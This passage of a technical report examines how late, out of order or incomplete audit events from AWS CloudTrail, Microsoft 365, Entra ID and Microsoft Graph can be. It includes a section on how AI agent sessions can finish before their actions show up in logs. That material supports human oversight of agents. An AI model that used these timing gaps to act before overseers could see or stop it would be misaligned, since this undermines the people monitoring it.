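# Delivery latency, ordering and completeness of cloud and SaaS audit events

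## How an audit event travels from the service to the reader

Cloud platforms, which rent out computing power and storage, and online software services (software as a service, or SaaS) keep audit logs of what happens in their customers' accounts. Each entry, called an audit event, records one action, including who did it, to which resource, when, and with what result. Security staff use these events to find out how an intruder got in, and engineers use them to find which change broke a system. The provider writes each event on its own machines, then passes a copy through several systems before the customer sees it. Each of those systems adds delay and can lose, repeat or reorder events.

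Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, runs its audit log through a service named CloudTrail. When a program deletes a file in S3, the AWS file store, it sends S3 a request, and CloudTrail can produce an event for that request. Here is an invented example, with only eight of the many fields that a real one has:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-09-14T14:02:11Z",
  "userIdentity": { "type": "IAMUser", "userName": "reports-service" },
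  "eventSource": "s3.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "DeleteObject",
  "requestParameters": { "bucketName": "example-reports", "key": "q2-summary.csv" },
  "requestID": "7F3A91C2D04E5B68",
  "eventID": "3b0c6c1e-52d7-4a8f-9e11-6d2f0a7c9b44",
  "eventCategory": "Data"
}
```

The account `reports-service` deleted the file `q2-summary.csv` from a bucket (S3's term for a container of files). The field `eventTime` holds the *event time*, the time the provider assigns to the action. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, this is when the service completed the request, by the clock of the machine that served it. S3 generates the request ID and also returns it to the program that made the request, which can save it and later match it to the log. CloudTrail generates the event ID, which is unique to the event. If the request had failed, the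 record would normally also have an `errorCode` field, although some services put the error in the response details instead.

The last field, `eventCategory`, gives the event's category, which determines whether CloudTrail records the event by default. A *management event* records an action on the configuration of a resource, such as creating a storage bucket or changing who may use it. A *data event* records an action on the contents of a resource, such as reading or deleting one stored file. CloudTrail delivers events through a trail, a setting that names a bucket to receive them. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* states that trails log management events by default and data events only on request. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* notes that the free 90-day history in every AWS account also omits data events. A customer who has changed no settings would therefore find a record if someone deleted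 a whole bucket, but not for the deleted file above. Data events cost extra and come in large numbers. For example, if a program deletes many files with a single `DeleteObjects` request, CloudTrail logs one event for the request and another for each file.

### From the request to the published batch

S3 first carries out the request and records the time, and the order of events is already a little uncertain at this point. If a program sends a slow request and then a quick one, the slow one may finish last and so have the later event time. AWS hosts generally synchronise their clocks over the network, but small differences between machines can remain. The sample records in AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts* give the time only to the second, so a program that makes ten calls within the same second gets ten records with the same event time.

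S3 then sends a record of the request to CloudTrail. A service may be unable to do this during an outage, which AWS describes as exceptionally rare. More often, the record arrives incomplete because CloudTrail limits the size of individual fields. For example, if the request parameters exceed 100 KB, CloudTrail normally omits them and keeps the rest. AWS says that heavy network traffic, connectivity problems and faults in CloudTrail itself can also delay delivery, in which case CloudTrail adds a field named `addendum` to the delayed event.

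How far a record travels depends on the service. AWS divides its data centres into geographic Regions. According to its CloudTrail FAQ, AWS captures and processes most activity in the Region where it occurs, then delivers the record to the Region of the customer's bucket. Some services, including the one that manages users and permissions, have a single worldwide address. AWS captures their events where that address is located and processes them where the customer set up the trail. If a program creates a user and starts a server within the same second, the two records will therefore take different routes.

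The next step is batching, which delays nearly every event even when everything else works. CloudTrail collects events into files and publishes a file to the customer's bucket about every five minutes, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*. *How fast is CloudTrail today?* (Cox, 2023) proposes a model of this process based on log files from Cox's company, the security firm Tracebit. The first event from a given account and Region opens a buffer and starts a timer, later events join the buffer, and CloudTrail writes the buffer to a file when the timer runs out. Cox had no inside knowledge and calls the model a simplification, but he tested it on 1,000 events from each of his accounts and Regions and found a close match. If the model is right, an event's delay depends mostly on when it happens to reach the buffer. The event that opens the buffer waits for the full period, and one that arrives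 just before the end hardly waits.

Batching also loses any order the events had, because CloudTrail does not sort the events within a file. CloudTrail may also deliver an event twice at this stage, because AWS designs it to deliver each event at least once. Both copies have the same event ID. If the customer has misconfigured the bucket, delivery fails and CloudTrail keeps retrying for 30 days, so an event may arrive weeks late or not at all.

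Microsoft 365, the suite that includes the Exchange mail service and the SharePoint file service, publishes its events in a similar way. According to Microsoft's *Office 365 Management Activity API reference*, Microsoft gathers events from many servers and data centres into downloadable batches called *content blobs*. Because Microsoft gathers events in many places at once, a blob can contain events that happened before those in an earlier blob, and Microsoft does not guarantee their order.

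The second time that matters is *availability time*, when the event is published and the customer can first read it. For a CloudTrail file, this is when the file arrives in the bucket, and for a Microsoft blob, it is the time in the `contentCreated` field.

### From the published batch to the customer's search screen

The customer's log system can detect a new batch either by waiting for a notice or by checking at intervals. S3 can send a notice whenever a file arrives, usually within seconds but sometimes after a minute or longer. AWS's *Amazon S3 Event Notifications* describes these notices, like CloudTrail's events, as designed for delivery at least once, so a collector that doesn't check whether it has already read a file will occasionally read the same one twice. Microsoft also offers notices for its content blobs. If the customer's server does not respond, Microsoft retries at growing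 intervals, may send notices out of order, and may eventually turn them off.

A collector that polls at intervals can miss late events if it selects them by event time. Suppose it asks every minute for the events of the past minute. An event that the provider publishes ten minutes late will fall into a window that the collector has already read, so the collector will never see it. Microsoft's content feed avoids this by listing blobs by availability time. Other Microsoft interfaces filter sign-in records by event time, so the collector has to allow for lateness itself. Secureworks' *Office 365 and Azure Data Availability*, a guide from a security company that collects such logs for its customers, describes one solution, in which several streams run side by side, some reading the most recent minutes and others going back over windows from tens of minutes to several hours ago. This second reading,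 called *lookback*, catches late events but fetches many events more than once, so the collector needs a reliable identifier to discard the copies.

Events can also be lost after the provider publishes them. A customer who stops a subscription to Microsoft's feed and restarts it later cannot retrieve events that became available in between. Each blob has an expiry time, which is seven days after publication in Microsoft's sample. A collector that is down for longer than that has to look for the expired events elsewhere.

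*Ingest time* is when the customer's own log system has stored the event. A stored event is not always searchable immediately. At Secureworks, the hand-over between components usually takes less than a minute, but batched writing and indexing can add tens of minutes before an analyst can find the event in a search. Automatic detection rules may run on the event before then, so an analyst can receive an alert but be unable to find the event that triggered it.

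The log store may change the event time. Azure Monitor, the log store of Microsoft's cloud platform, keeps three timestamps for each record: when it was created at the source, when it was received and when it was stored. According to Microsoft's guide to Azure Monitor, if the creation time is more than two days before the time of receipt, Azure Monitor replaces it with the time of receipt. A record that arrives three days late would then look as if the action had just happened, and its delay calculated from these fields would be close to zero.

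### Delivery delay, and why its average misleads

*Delivery delay* is availability time minus event time. If the CloudTrail file with the invented deletion lands in the bucket at 14:05:40, the delivery delay is 3 minutes 29 seconds. If the customer's system has stored the event by 14:07:05, that adds 1 minute 25 seconds, which the customer can shorten with a faster collector. The customer has much less influence over the delivery delay, so it helps to keep the two separate when comparing published figures. Some figures cover the time until publication, others the time until a search finds the event.

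The average is a poor summary of delivery delays because a rare, very long delay barely changes it. If 9,999 of 10,000 events arrive after 150 seconds and one arrives after 16 hours, the late event raises the average by less than six seconds, to about 156 seconds. The example is simplified, but its proportions are realistic. Cox found an average delay of around two and a half minutes in his company's accounts and a longest delay of more than 16 hours.

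*Percentiles* show more of the spread. A percentile is the value below which a given share of cases falls, so a 99th-percentile delay of 5 minutes means that 99% of events arrive within 5 minutes. The 50th percentile, or median, describes the typical event, and the 95th and 99th describe the slow ones. Percentiles can also miss a very late event. In the example above, the 99th percentile is 150 seconds, the same as the median, and only the maximum shows the straggler. For Azure Monitor, Microsoft likewise recommends percentiles for general trends and the maximum for finding short spikes.

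A series of events is complete only when its slowest event has arrived, so slow events matter more to someone who needs a whole series than to someone who needs one event. If 1% of events take longer than 5 minutes and delays are independent, a series of 200 events has an 87% chance of including at least one of those slow events. The true chance is probably lower, because delays are not quite independent when events travel in shared batches and a fault tends to hold up many at once.

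### What changes when the account holder is an AI agent

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* adopts a working definition of an *AI agent* as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool might be a command line or a connection to a cloud account, which the agent can use to send requests like the deletion above. An *agent session* is one continuous run of an agent, from its first action to its last. It may include several turns, each covering the work between one human input and the next.

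Agents can send requests one after another as fast as services respond, and a single request may trigger others. When a caller asks AWS CloudFormation to build resources from a template, CloudFormation calls other services on the caller's behalf, and CloudTrail records those calls too. So the number of events in a session can far exceed the number of decisions the agent made, and many of those events can have the same event time.

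An agent's work may also be over before any of it appears in a log. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports a median turn of around 45 seconds, so half of all turns end well within one of CloudTrail's five-minute publishing intervals. The longest turns last much longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which is long enough for a reader to receive the first events and step in while the agent is still working. These figures describe programming sessions, many of which may never touch a cloud account, so they measure how long agents run, not how many audit events they cause.

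The `userIdentity` field identifies the credentials behind a request, but agents often share credentials with people or other programs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) presents a survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell the activity of agents from that of humans. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) adds from the same survey that 43% of organisations run agents under a shared or generic service account, 31% let them operate under a human user's identity, and 36% give each agent its own identity. The shares overlap because many organisations do several of these things at once. The figures are self-reported, and 12% of organisations did not know how their agents appeared. In the invented record, `reports-service` could be an agent, a nightly script or an engineer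 who borrowed the password, and none of the eight fields shows which.

Someone deciding whether to stop a running agent cannot wait for every late event to reach the log. How useful the log is to them depends on how late events arrive, in what order, and how much of the agent's activity is missing.

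## Delivery delay in AWS CloudTrail

AWS gives five minutes as its general figure for CloudTrail's delivery delay, but describes it in two ways. *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files* states that CloudTrail typically delivers logs "within an average of about 5 minutes" of a request, and that AWS does not guarantee this time. An average of five minutes would allow many events to take longer. The AWS FAQ states that CloudTrail typically delivers an event within five minutes, which makes the figure closer to an upper limit. Cox's measurements fit the FAQ's version better.

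Some AWS pages still give an older figure of 15 minutes. According to AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs* for its Chinese Regions, CloudTrail typically delivers an event within 15 minutes and delivers files about every five. These figures are compatible if an event sometimes misses a file or two, but AWS does not explain the 15-minute figure there. It may reflect slower delivery in China or outdated text. Cox reports that AWS replaced the 15-minute figure in its documentation in March 2023. A collector that waits 15 minutes before treating a period as complete is slower than necessary for most events but catches more of the late ones.

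AWS's guide also refers readers to CloudTrail's service level agreement (SLA), a contract in which a provider promises a credit on the bill if a service falls below a stated level. Two independent directories, Ecosyste.ms and Cloud Atlas, list that level as 99.9%, which Cloud Atlas labels as uptime. Uptime measures how much of the time a service works, so it does not by itself limit how late an event may arrive. Cox wrote in 2023 that AWS offered no SLA on the delay, and AWS still does not guarantee a delivery time.

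The agreements for the services that receive CloudTrail's events do not fill this gap either. Under the *Amazon CloudWatch Service Level Agreement*, AWS commits to using "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep several functions available for 99.9% of each month, including the calls that write data to CloudWatch Logs, AWS's store for log text. If uptime falls below that level, AWS gives a credit of 10%, which rises to 25% below 99% and to 100% below 95%. For EventBridge, which passes events to programs that react to them, the threshold is 99.99%. But if CloudTrail holds an event for four hours and CloudWatch Logs then accepts it at once, AWS has met its CloudWatch commitment in full despite the delay.

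### Documented timing by route

Customers can receive CloudTrail events as files in S3 or by several other routes. AWS's CloudTrail pages give the delivery delay in minutes for only some of these routes.

| Route | Timing in AWS's CloudTrail pages |
|---|---|
| Files in S3 | Average of about 5 minutes, not guaranteed; a new file about every 5 minutes |
| CloudWatch Logs, through a trail | The same average, with no separate figure |
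| CloudWatch, by direct delivery | "Real-time log collection", without a figure |
| EventBridge | No separate figure in the FAQ's answers on timeliness |
| Event history and its lookup call | No separate figure in the FAQ's answers on timeliness |
| CloudTrail Lake | "Near real-time", without a figure |
| Insights events in S3 | Typically within 30 minutes of the unusual activity |

A trail can send the same events to S3 and to CloudWatch Logs, but the delay may differ between them. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* describes delivery to both and gives a single average. In *Why Does CloudTrail Take 10-15 Minutes to Log IAM User ConsoleLogin Failures?*, a question on AWS's public forum, a customer who had turned on CloudWatch Logs reported that failed sign-ins took 10 to 15 minutes to appear there or in the event history. In the accepted answer, an expert repeats the five-minute figure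 and adds that customers cannot change the interval, because batching keeps the service reliable during attacks and partial failures. The answer does not explain the other five to ten minutes. The customer's report is weak evidence, because it gives no method and the estimate may include time spent waiting for a screen to refresh, but it is still a reason not to assume that figures for S3 hold for other routes.

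AWS also lets customers send CloudTrail events straight to CloudWatch without setting up a trail. Its FAQ lists real-time log collection as a benefit, but this describes what CloudWatch can do with events and sets no limit on how long after an action they arrive. The FAQ also lists EventBridge, under its former name CloudWatch Events, as a destination for management and data events. Cox names EventBridge and CloudWatch Logs as alternatives to S3 but measured only delivery to S3.

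The event history, a free 90-day record of management events, needs no trail and keeps working after a customer stops or deletes one. Each search covers one Region, so tracing an agent that worked in four Regions takes four searches. Programs search the history with the `LookupEvents` call, which can filter by a time range and one attribute, such as a user name. According to AWS Fundamentals, an independent site about AWS, this call has a fixed limit of two requests per second. A security team looking up 600 user names therefore needs at least five minutes per Region, about as long as CloudTrail takes to publish a file.

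CloudTrail Lake, which stores events for customers to search with SQL, has been closed to new customers since 31 May 2026, according to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change* and its main user guide. AWS's FAQ still invites new customers to enable Lake, but it is out of date. Existing customers can continue to use the service, but AWS adds in the Chinese edition of the availability change notice that Lake will receive only critical bug fixes and security updates. AWS recommends CloudWatch instead, and customers can import their Lake data into CloudWatch Logs.

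Unlike the other routes, CloudTrail Insights produces its own events. It compares the number of requests in an account and Region with the usual level and records an event when the number is abnormal. AWS's example is a faulty script that repeats a call in a loop, and an agent stuck in a loop could trigger an event in the same way. AWS typically delivers Insights events within 30 minutes of the activity, by which time nearly all agent turns of the length that Anthropic reports would have ended. The first events can take up to 36 hours to arrive after a customer turns the feature on.

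### Tracebit's measurement

Cox's figures for delivery to S3 are much more detailed than AWS's. He published them in November 2023 for Tracebit, which places decoy resources in its customers' cloud accounts and watches CloudTrail for signs of an intruder. The company therefore benefits if readers believe that CloudTrail is prompt, but Cox published his queries, so other AWS customers can run them on their own logs.

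A CloudTrail log file records the time of each event but not when the file arrived. Cox used Athena, an AWS service that runs database queries on files in S3 and can also show when S3 last modified each file. He calculated each event's delivery delay by subtracting the event time from the file's modification time. He used one week of events from all of Tracebit's own accounts and no customer data.

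The average delay was two and a half minutes, and the 99th percentile was just over five. Fewer than 1 event in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, which would be up to about 330 a day for a company that records a million events daily. Cox examined the events that took several hours and found nothing about them that might have caused the delay.

Cox's query could count only events that had arrived by the time he ran it, so the figures leave out any that CloudTrail delivered later or never delivered. The figures also come from one company in one week, nearly three years ago, and Cox warns that other workloads might give quite different results. However, AWS still publishes files about every five minutes, so the main source of delay in his data probably remains.

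Cox first looked for differences between AWS services. Events from EC2 took twice as long to arrive, on average, as events from S3. He then sampled 10,000 events of each of four request types and plotted their delays against when they occurred within a five-minute cycle. The plots had horizontal and diagonal bands, and he began to suspect that the services used different delivery mechanisms. He later attributed most of the patterns to Tracebit's own usage, such as programs that send a request at regular intervals or always follow one request with another. Tracebit also used S3 far more than EC2, so the difference in delay could come from the volume of events alone.

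To test this, he compared events from a single service, STS, which issues temporary credentials, in Tracebit's busiest account. In the busiest Region, the average delay was 2 minutes 44 seconds, and delays were spread evenly up to five minutes, by which point nearly all events had arrived. In the quietest Region, nearly every event took five minutes. Since the service and account were the same, traffic volume is the most likely reason for the difference.

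### The buffer model and the average delay

Cox's buffer model, in which CloudTrail writes out each file a fixed time T after the file's first event, accounts for the delays in both Regions. In a quiet Region, most events arrive alone, so each one opens a new buffer and waits the full five minutes. In a busy Region, most events join an open buffer and wait only for the time that remains. The model also predicts each event's delay. For example, if an event happened two minutes after the first event in its file, its delay should be about three minutes. Cox found this pattern when he tested the model.

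The model also gives a formula for the average delay. Suppose that events in one account and Region occur at random, at an average rate of r per minute, and that writing the file takes no time. Each file starts with one event, which waits T minutes. During those T minutes, rT more events arrive on average. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, so these events wait T/2 minutes on average. The total waiting time per file is therefore T + rT × T/2 on average, and the file contains 1 + rT events on average. Dividing the total waiting time by the number of events gives:

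```
average delay = T(1 + rT/2) / (1 + rT)
```

When events are very rare, the average is close to T, and when they are very frequent, it is close to T/2. The share of events that open a buffer, and so wait the full time, is 1/(1 + rT). With T = 5 minutes, the results are:

| Traffic in one account and Region | Share of events that wait the full 5 minutes | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| One event every 100 minutes | 95% | 4.9 minutes |
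| One event every 10 minutes | 67% | 4.2 minutes |
| One event a minute | 17% | 2.9 minutes |
| Ten events a minute | 2% | 2.5 minutes |

AWS's average delay of about five minutes could therefore be right for a nearly idle account, and Cox's average of two and a half minutes could be right for a busy one.

Cox's busiest Region allows a rough check of the formula. Its average delay of 2 minutes 44 seconds corresponds to about two events a minute, and at that rate about one event in eleven would open a buffer. Because that is more than 5% of events, the 95th-percentile delay should be the full five minutes, and Cox reports that the 95th percentile was always a few seconds above that. The rate is less certain, because small changes in the average alter it a lot. If CloudTrail took five seconds to write the file, the same average would correspond to about three events a minute.

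The formula assumes that events occur at random times, but an agent's requests come in bursts. If an agent works for 45 seconds in an otherwise idle Region, its first request opens a buffer, the rest join it, and the whole session appears in one file about five minutes after it began. The last event has a delay of only 4 minutes 15 seconds, but nobody can read any of the session in the log while the agent is working. In a busy Region, a buffer is usually open already, so the file may appear at any point in the next five minutes. There is a chance of about 15% (45 seconds out of 5 minutes) that it appears while the agent is still working, in which case the reader sees the start of the session early but waits about five minutes more for the rest. Each Region has its own buffer, so if the agent works in several Regions at once, the parts of the session arrive at different times.

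Cox asks whether a customer could shorten the delay in a quiet Region by sending a small, harmless request every 30 seconds or so, but does not answer the question. Under the model, a real event at a random moment would wait a little over two and a half minutes on average instead of five, because one of these requests would usually have opened the buffer already. The longest wait would still be five minutes, and the log would gain 2,880 events per Region per day.

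### Delays of hours

Under the buffer model, no event can wait longer than T plus the time it takes to write the file. Cox's slowest event took more than 16 hours, over 190 times T, so the model cannot fully explain the delays. Cox acknowledges this, and also notes that CloudTrail limits each log file to 50 MB, so a busy account and Region can receive more than one file in five minutes. When that happens, some events wait less time than the model predicts.

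Delays of hours must have another cause, such as a fault between a service and CloudTrail or a backlog inside CloudTrail. AWS reported such a backlog on 16 August 2022. According to the AWS notice reproduced in IsDown's *CloudTrail event delivery delays* (2022), CloudTrail started to process events late in US-EAST-1, an AWS Region in Virginia, at 9:33 a.m. Pacific time, and events there could arrive as much as four hours late. AWS said it would process all events after 12:57 p.m. immediately and expected to clear the backlog by 3:30 p.m.

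New events could therefore arrive before older ones until the backlog cleared. Someone who opened the log at 1:30 p.m. could have found events from the past half hour arriving normally while events from that morning were still missing. So seeing recent events in the log does not show that earlier ones have arrived. The `addendum` field that CloudTrail adds to delayed events does not help, because the reader sees it only once the event has arrived.

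A backlog also delays many customers' events at once. If most long delays come from faults like this one, a rate such as 1 in 3,000 overstates the risk on an ordinary day and greatly understates it during a fault. Status pages are a poor guide to how long the delays last. IsDown, which collects providers' status notices, lists the August 2022 incident as minor and four minutes long, although AWS's own notice covers several hours.

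Late events can also be hard to find after they arrive. CloudTrail sorts log files into folders by year, month and day, and according to AWS the date is when CloudTrail published the file. If an event happens at 10 p.m. on 14 September and arrives 16 hours late, its file goes into the 15 September folder, so a search of the 14 September folder misses it. Even an ordinary delay of a few minutes can put an event from just before midnight in the next day's folder. Searching the folders for the day of the action and the day after finds every event that is up to 24 hours late.

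### When CloudTrail cannot write to the bucket

A mistake by the customer, such as removing CloudTrail's permission to write to the bucket, can cause a much longer delay than a fault at AWS. CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver the log files for 30 days, and AWS charges for the undelivered events at the usual rates during that time. To avoid the charges, the customer has to delete the trail.

For example, a customer might break the bucket's permissions on 1 September and repair them on 11 October, 40 days later. AWS does not specify whether the 30 days are counted separately for each file. If they are, CloudTrail will not deliver the files from the first ten days, but files from 11 September onwards can still arrive, some almost 30 days late.

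The event history can fill part of the gap, since the customer could look up management events from 1 September there until the end of November. But it omits data events. If an agent deleted individual files in the first ten days of September, the customer would have no CloudTrail record of the deletions unless the trail had also sent its events elsewhere, such as to CloudWatch Logs.

The customer may take a while to notice the problem, because an empty folder is normal in a quiet Region. CloudTrail delivers no files when an account makes no requests. According to AWS, if the customer turns on log file integrity validation, which checks whether anyone has altered the logs, CloudTrail also delivers an hourly digest file to the same bucket with information about the log files it has delivered. If the digests stop arriving too, a broken bucket or trail is a more likely explanation than a lack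 of activity.

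## Delivery delay in Microsoft 365, Entra ID and Azure

Several Microsoft 365 services keep their own logs. Exchange has logs of mailbox activity and of administrators' changes. Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory), which manages accounts and sign-ins, has a sign-in log and an audit log. The *unified audit log* gathers events from these and other services, including SharePoint and Teams, so that an administrator can search them together.

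The same event can appear in two logs at very different times. *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data* (Michev, 2023), by a Microsoft 365 blogger, collects delay figures that Microsoft published and later removed. Microsoft documented a delay of up to 24 hours for sign-ins in the unified audit log, but a 99th-percentile delay of 5 minutes in Entra ID's own log. If someone checks the unified log an hour after an agent ran and finds no sign-in from its account, the agent may still have signed in, and the event may already be in Entra ID's log.

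### Microsoft's figure for the unified audit log

According to Microsoft's *Search the audit log*, as of January 2026, records from core services such as Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams typically become available 60 to 90 minutes after the event. Records from other services may take longer, and Microsoft gives no figure for them. Microsoft "doesn't commit to a specific time" because problems outside the audit service, such as a server outage, can delay records.

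These figures are 12 to 18 times CloudTrail's five minutes and longer than nearly all the agent turns Anthropic measured. An agent could work on SharePoint files for 45 minutes and stop before its first deletion would typically be searchable.

Microsoft does not define "typically". It could mean that half of all records arrive within 90 minutes or that 99% do. In the first case, a customer would have to wait much longer before the records for a given period were probably complete.

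The 60 to 90 minutes end when a search can return the record, so they don't include the time the search takes. Microsoft runs each search as a job that may wait in a queue. One account can run ten jobs at once, only one of which can be unfiltered. Microsoft keeps finished jobs for 30 days, but a job that finished at 3 p.m. presumably omits records that reached the log at 3:20 p.m., so an investigator who reopens it needs to run the search again to see them.

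### The withdrawn table

Until April 2022, Microsoft published a table that divided 18 services and features into those whose records could take up to 30 minutes to appear in a search and those whose records could take up to 24 hours. Microsoft then replaced the table with the current wording.

Microsoft's documentation originally gave a maximum delay of 30 minutes for Exchange and SharePoint, and later gave a typical delay of 60 to 90 minutes. Delivery may have become slower, or Microsoft may have chosen a more cautious figure. Michev found no explanation and considers the change part of Microsoft's habit of removing useful information from its documentation. He also warns that the old values were only what Microsoft expected at the time and that Microsoft no longer endorses them.

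The old range was still in use in November 2025, including on one of Microsoft's own pages. In a training unit on its audit products, Microsoft told readers that records take between 30 minutes and 24 hours to appear. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, repeated the range for government bodies and others that build on Microsoft's cloud. ASD's *Audit and Logging* gives a delay for each of 15 applications:

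| Delay according to ASD | Applications |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive, Teams, Power BI, Stream, Forms, Workplace Analytics, eDiscovery |
| 24 hours | Entra ID, Dynamics 365, Power Apps, Power Automate, Yammer, Sway |

ASD probably took these values from an early version of Microsoft's table, since they include Sway, a presentation tool missing from the version Michev preserved. Other details on the page look outdated too. ASD says audit logging is off by default, but Microsoft turns it on by default for enterprise customers.

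Software vendors also repeat the old figures. *Office 365 Event Latency*, a help page from the security company LevelBlue, gives a delay of up to 30 minutes and sometimes 24 hours or more. The page refers readers to Microsoft's search page for a table of delays by service, but Microsoft removed that table more than four years ago.

Someone who relies on the old table could stop looking too early. Under ASD's figures, a team investigating a SharePoint deletion that happened at 2 p.m. would expect to find the record by 2:30 p.m. Under Microsoft's current figures, the record typically arrives between 3 p.m. and 3:30 p.m., so an empty search at 2:45 p.m. is very weak evidence that the record is missing. The old figure for Entra ID is safer, because a team that waits 24 hours will catch most late events.

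### Downloading events in content blobs

Programs can read the unified audit log through the Office 365 Management Activity API, which Microsoft recommends over scripts that run searches. The customer registers the program in Entra ID and gives it permission to read the organisation's activity data. The program then subscribes to the events it needs, lists the available content blobs and downloads them.

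The program subscribes separately to each type of content. Microsoft offers five types: Entra ID events, Exchange events, SharePoint events, data loss prevention events (which concern rules against leaking sensitive data) and a general type for everything else, including Teams events.

The first blobs can take up to 12 hours to become available after a subscription starts. A customer who subscribes only after discovering a problem with an agent might have to wait that long for events, but can still search the audit log by hand in the meantime. The delay applies to each subscription, so a customer who already collects SharePoint events and later adds Exchange may have to wait again.

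The program requests a list of the blobs of one content type that became available within a period. Each period includes its start time but not its end time, so a blob that became available at exactly 14:10 appears in the list for 14:10 to 14:20, not the one for 14:00 to 14:10. A program can therefore read consecutive periods without gaps or overlaps.

A program can miss blobs without noticing if it requests too long a period or reads only the first page of a list. Microsoft advises against requesting more than 24 hours at a time because the results may be incomplete. It also splits long lists into pages and puts the address of the next page in the response's header. If the program specifies no period, it receives the list for the past 24 hours.

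The program registers a web address to receive Microsoft's notices of new blobs. Microsoft sends a test message to the address and creates the subscription only if the address responds. If notices stop, the program can still list and download blobs while the subscription is active. Microsoft keeps a history of its notices but advises customers not to use it to work out which blobs exist.

The program downloads each blob from the web address in its list entry. Microsoft's sample blob contains three Entra ID events: a failed sign-in, a successful sign-in 15 seconds later, and the creation of a user 81 seconds after that. Each event has its own identifier and event time, and the events in a blob may be in any order.

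An event's delivery delay is the blob's `contentCreated` time minus the event's `CreationTime`. LevelBlue states that log timestamps in a blob reflect when Microsoft created the blob, but the sample contradicts this, since its three events have three different times. Secureworks also takes the event time from `CreationTime`. A log system that recorded `contentCreated` as the event time would calculate a delay of zero for every event.

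The collector need not add much delay. Secureworks, for example, typically lists new blobs about once a minute. However, Microsoft limits how often programs can send requests. A program gets its own allowance if it includes its publisher's identifier in each request. Programs that omit the identifier share one allowance, so heavy use by one could slow the others.

Microsoft's API reference gives no typical delay after the first blobs. Microsoft also has a troubleshooting page for the API, which, according to Secureworks, gives typical ranges that depend on the service but no guaranteed maximum for notices. Companies whose products use the API publish figures that differ widely:

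- Netwrix's *Why do I receive my SharePoint Online audit data too late* gives about 15 minutes for SharePoint events once collection is running, and up to a few days during maintenance at Microsoft.
- Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, warns that metrics from the API may be two to four hours behind, and occasionally six.
- LevelBlue regards a delay of more than five days as a possible fault. According to LevelBlue, Microsoft advises customers to check its service health page or contact support.

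None of the three companies explains how it arrived at its figures. The figures also cover different things, since Dynatrace counts events to produce metrics and Netwrix collects individual changes. Netwrix's 15 minutes is well below Microsoft's 60 to 90, so a customer should measure the delay before relying on that figure. The long delays are more useful as a warning that a missing event may still arrive days later, although some never arrive.

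### Sign-ins and directory changes in Entra ID

Entra ID's own logs are faster, but Microsoft no longer documents by how much. According to its withdrawn page, 95% of events appeared within 2 minutes and 99% within 5 in both the sign-in log and the audit log, which records changes such as the creation of a user. Michev reports that Microsoft last edited the page in May 2019 and removed it some time after October 2022.

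In its place, Microsoft now describes the steps that delay an event. Log processors read the details of a sign-in and put them in a queue, and another stage checks whether the event succeeded or failed. Entra ID then publishes successful events to services such as Azure Monitor, and an administrator can then see them. Microsoft adds that the real process has many more steps, and that the type and amount of data also affect the delay. It gives no figure for an ordinary sign-in.

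The figures Microsoft gives are mostly for initial set-up. Customers should expect to wait 24 hours for the first data after connecting a new storage account or security log system. The wait can be up to three days for a Log Analytics workspace, where Azure Monitor stores logs for searching. The three-day figure comes from a passage about first-time set-up, so it probably does not apply to every later event.

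The last sign-in shown on a user's profile can also be up to 24 hours out of date. If an agent signed in this morning for the first time in months, an administrator checking its profile could still think the account was dormant. Microsoft directs administrators who need the latest sign-in to the sign-in log.

#### A hand-timed trial

A small trial from April 2025 gives some idea of the current delay. In *David Cowen Sunday Funday Challenge*, the blogger ogmini (2025) timed five actions in an organisation with a Microsoft 365 Business Standard subscription, refreshing the log in the Entra admin centre after each one until the record appeared.

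| Action | Time until the record appeared |
|---|---|
| Successful sign-in | 3 min 54 s |
| Failed sign-in | 3 min 54 s |
| Creating a user | 57 s |
| Giving a user an administrator role | 1 min 15 s |
| Deleting a user | About 2 min, as reported |

The published times put the record's arrival almost eight minutes before the deletion, probably because one digit is wrong. If ogmini found the record at 4:57:15 p.m. instead of 4:47:15 p.m., the delay was 2 minutes 11 seconds, which matches the reported figure.

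The event times were within about two seconds of ogmini's clock, so the delay affected when the records appeared, not the times in them. The successful sign-in produced four records within three seconds, one marked as interrupted and three as successful. Counting sign-in records could therefore overstate how often an agent signed in.

Both sign-in records arrived within the five-minute wait given in Microsoft's instructions, as quoted by ogmini, but they took nearly twice as long as the old 95th percentile of 2 minutes. If that figure still held and the two delays were independent, the chance of both taking longer than 2 minutes would be 1 in 400. Delivery may have slowed since 2019, the admin centre may show sign-ins later than other routes do, or a temporary backlog may have delayed both records.

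One person timed each action once, in one organisation, so the trial cannot show how late the slowest events arrive. It also covers only the admin centre, because ogmini lacked the licence needed to read the logs through Microsoft Graph.

### Requests to Microsoft Graph

Microsoft Graph is the interface programs use to read and change data in Microsoft 365 and Entra ID. An agent that sends email or deletes files by running code may well use it. Microsoft Graph activity logs record every request that Graph receives and processes for an organisation, including those from Microsoft's own applications. The customer has to turn the logs on, which requires a premium Entra ID licence and an Azure destination for them.

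In most regions, according to Microsoft, these events reach the destination within 30 minutes. Less commonly, some take up to 2 hours.

The event time in these logs is when Graph received the request, whereas CloudTrail records when the service completed it. The difference rarely matters, but a slow request can take several seconds, long enough for an agent to do something else in AWS. The Graph record contains the request's duration in milliseconds, which a reader can add to the event time to compare the two logs.

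Suppose an agent signs in at 2 p.m. and uses Graph to delete a SharePoint file at 2:02 p.m. If delays match documented or measured figures, the sign-in appears in Entra ID's log at about 2:04 p.m., the Graph request reaches the customer's log store by 2:32 p.m., and the SharePoint event appears in the unified audit log between 3:02 p.m. and 3:32 p.m. The Graph record contains the request's method and URL, so someone reading the logs could learn of the deletion at least half an hour before SharePoint's record arrived.

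### The activity and resource logs in Azure

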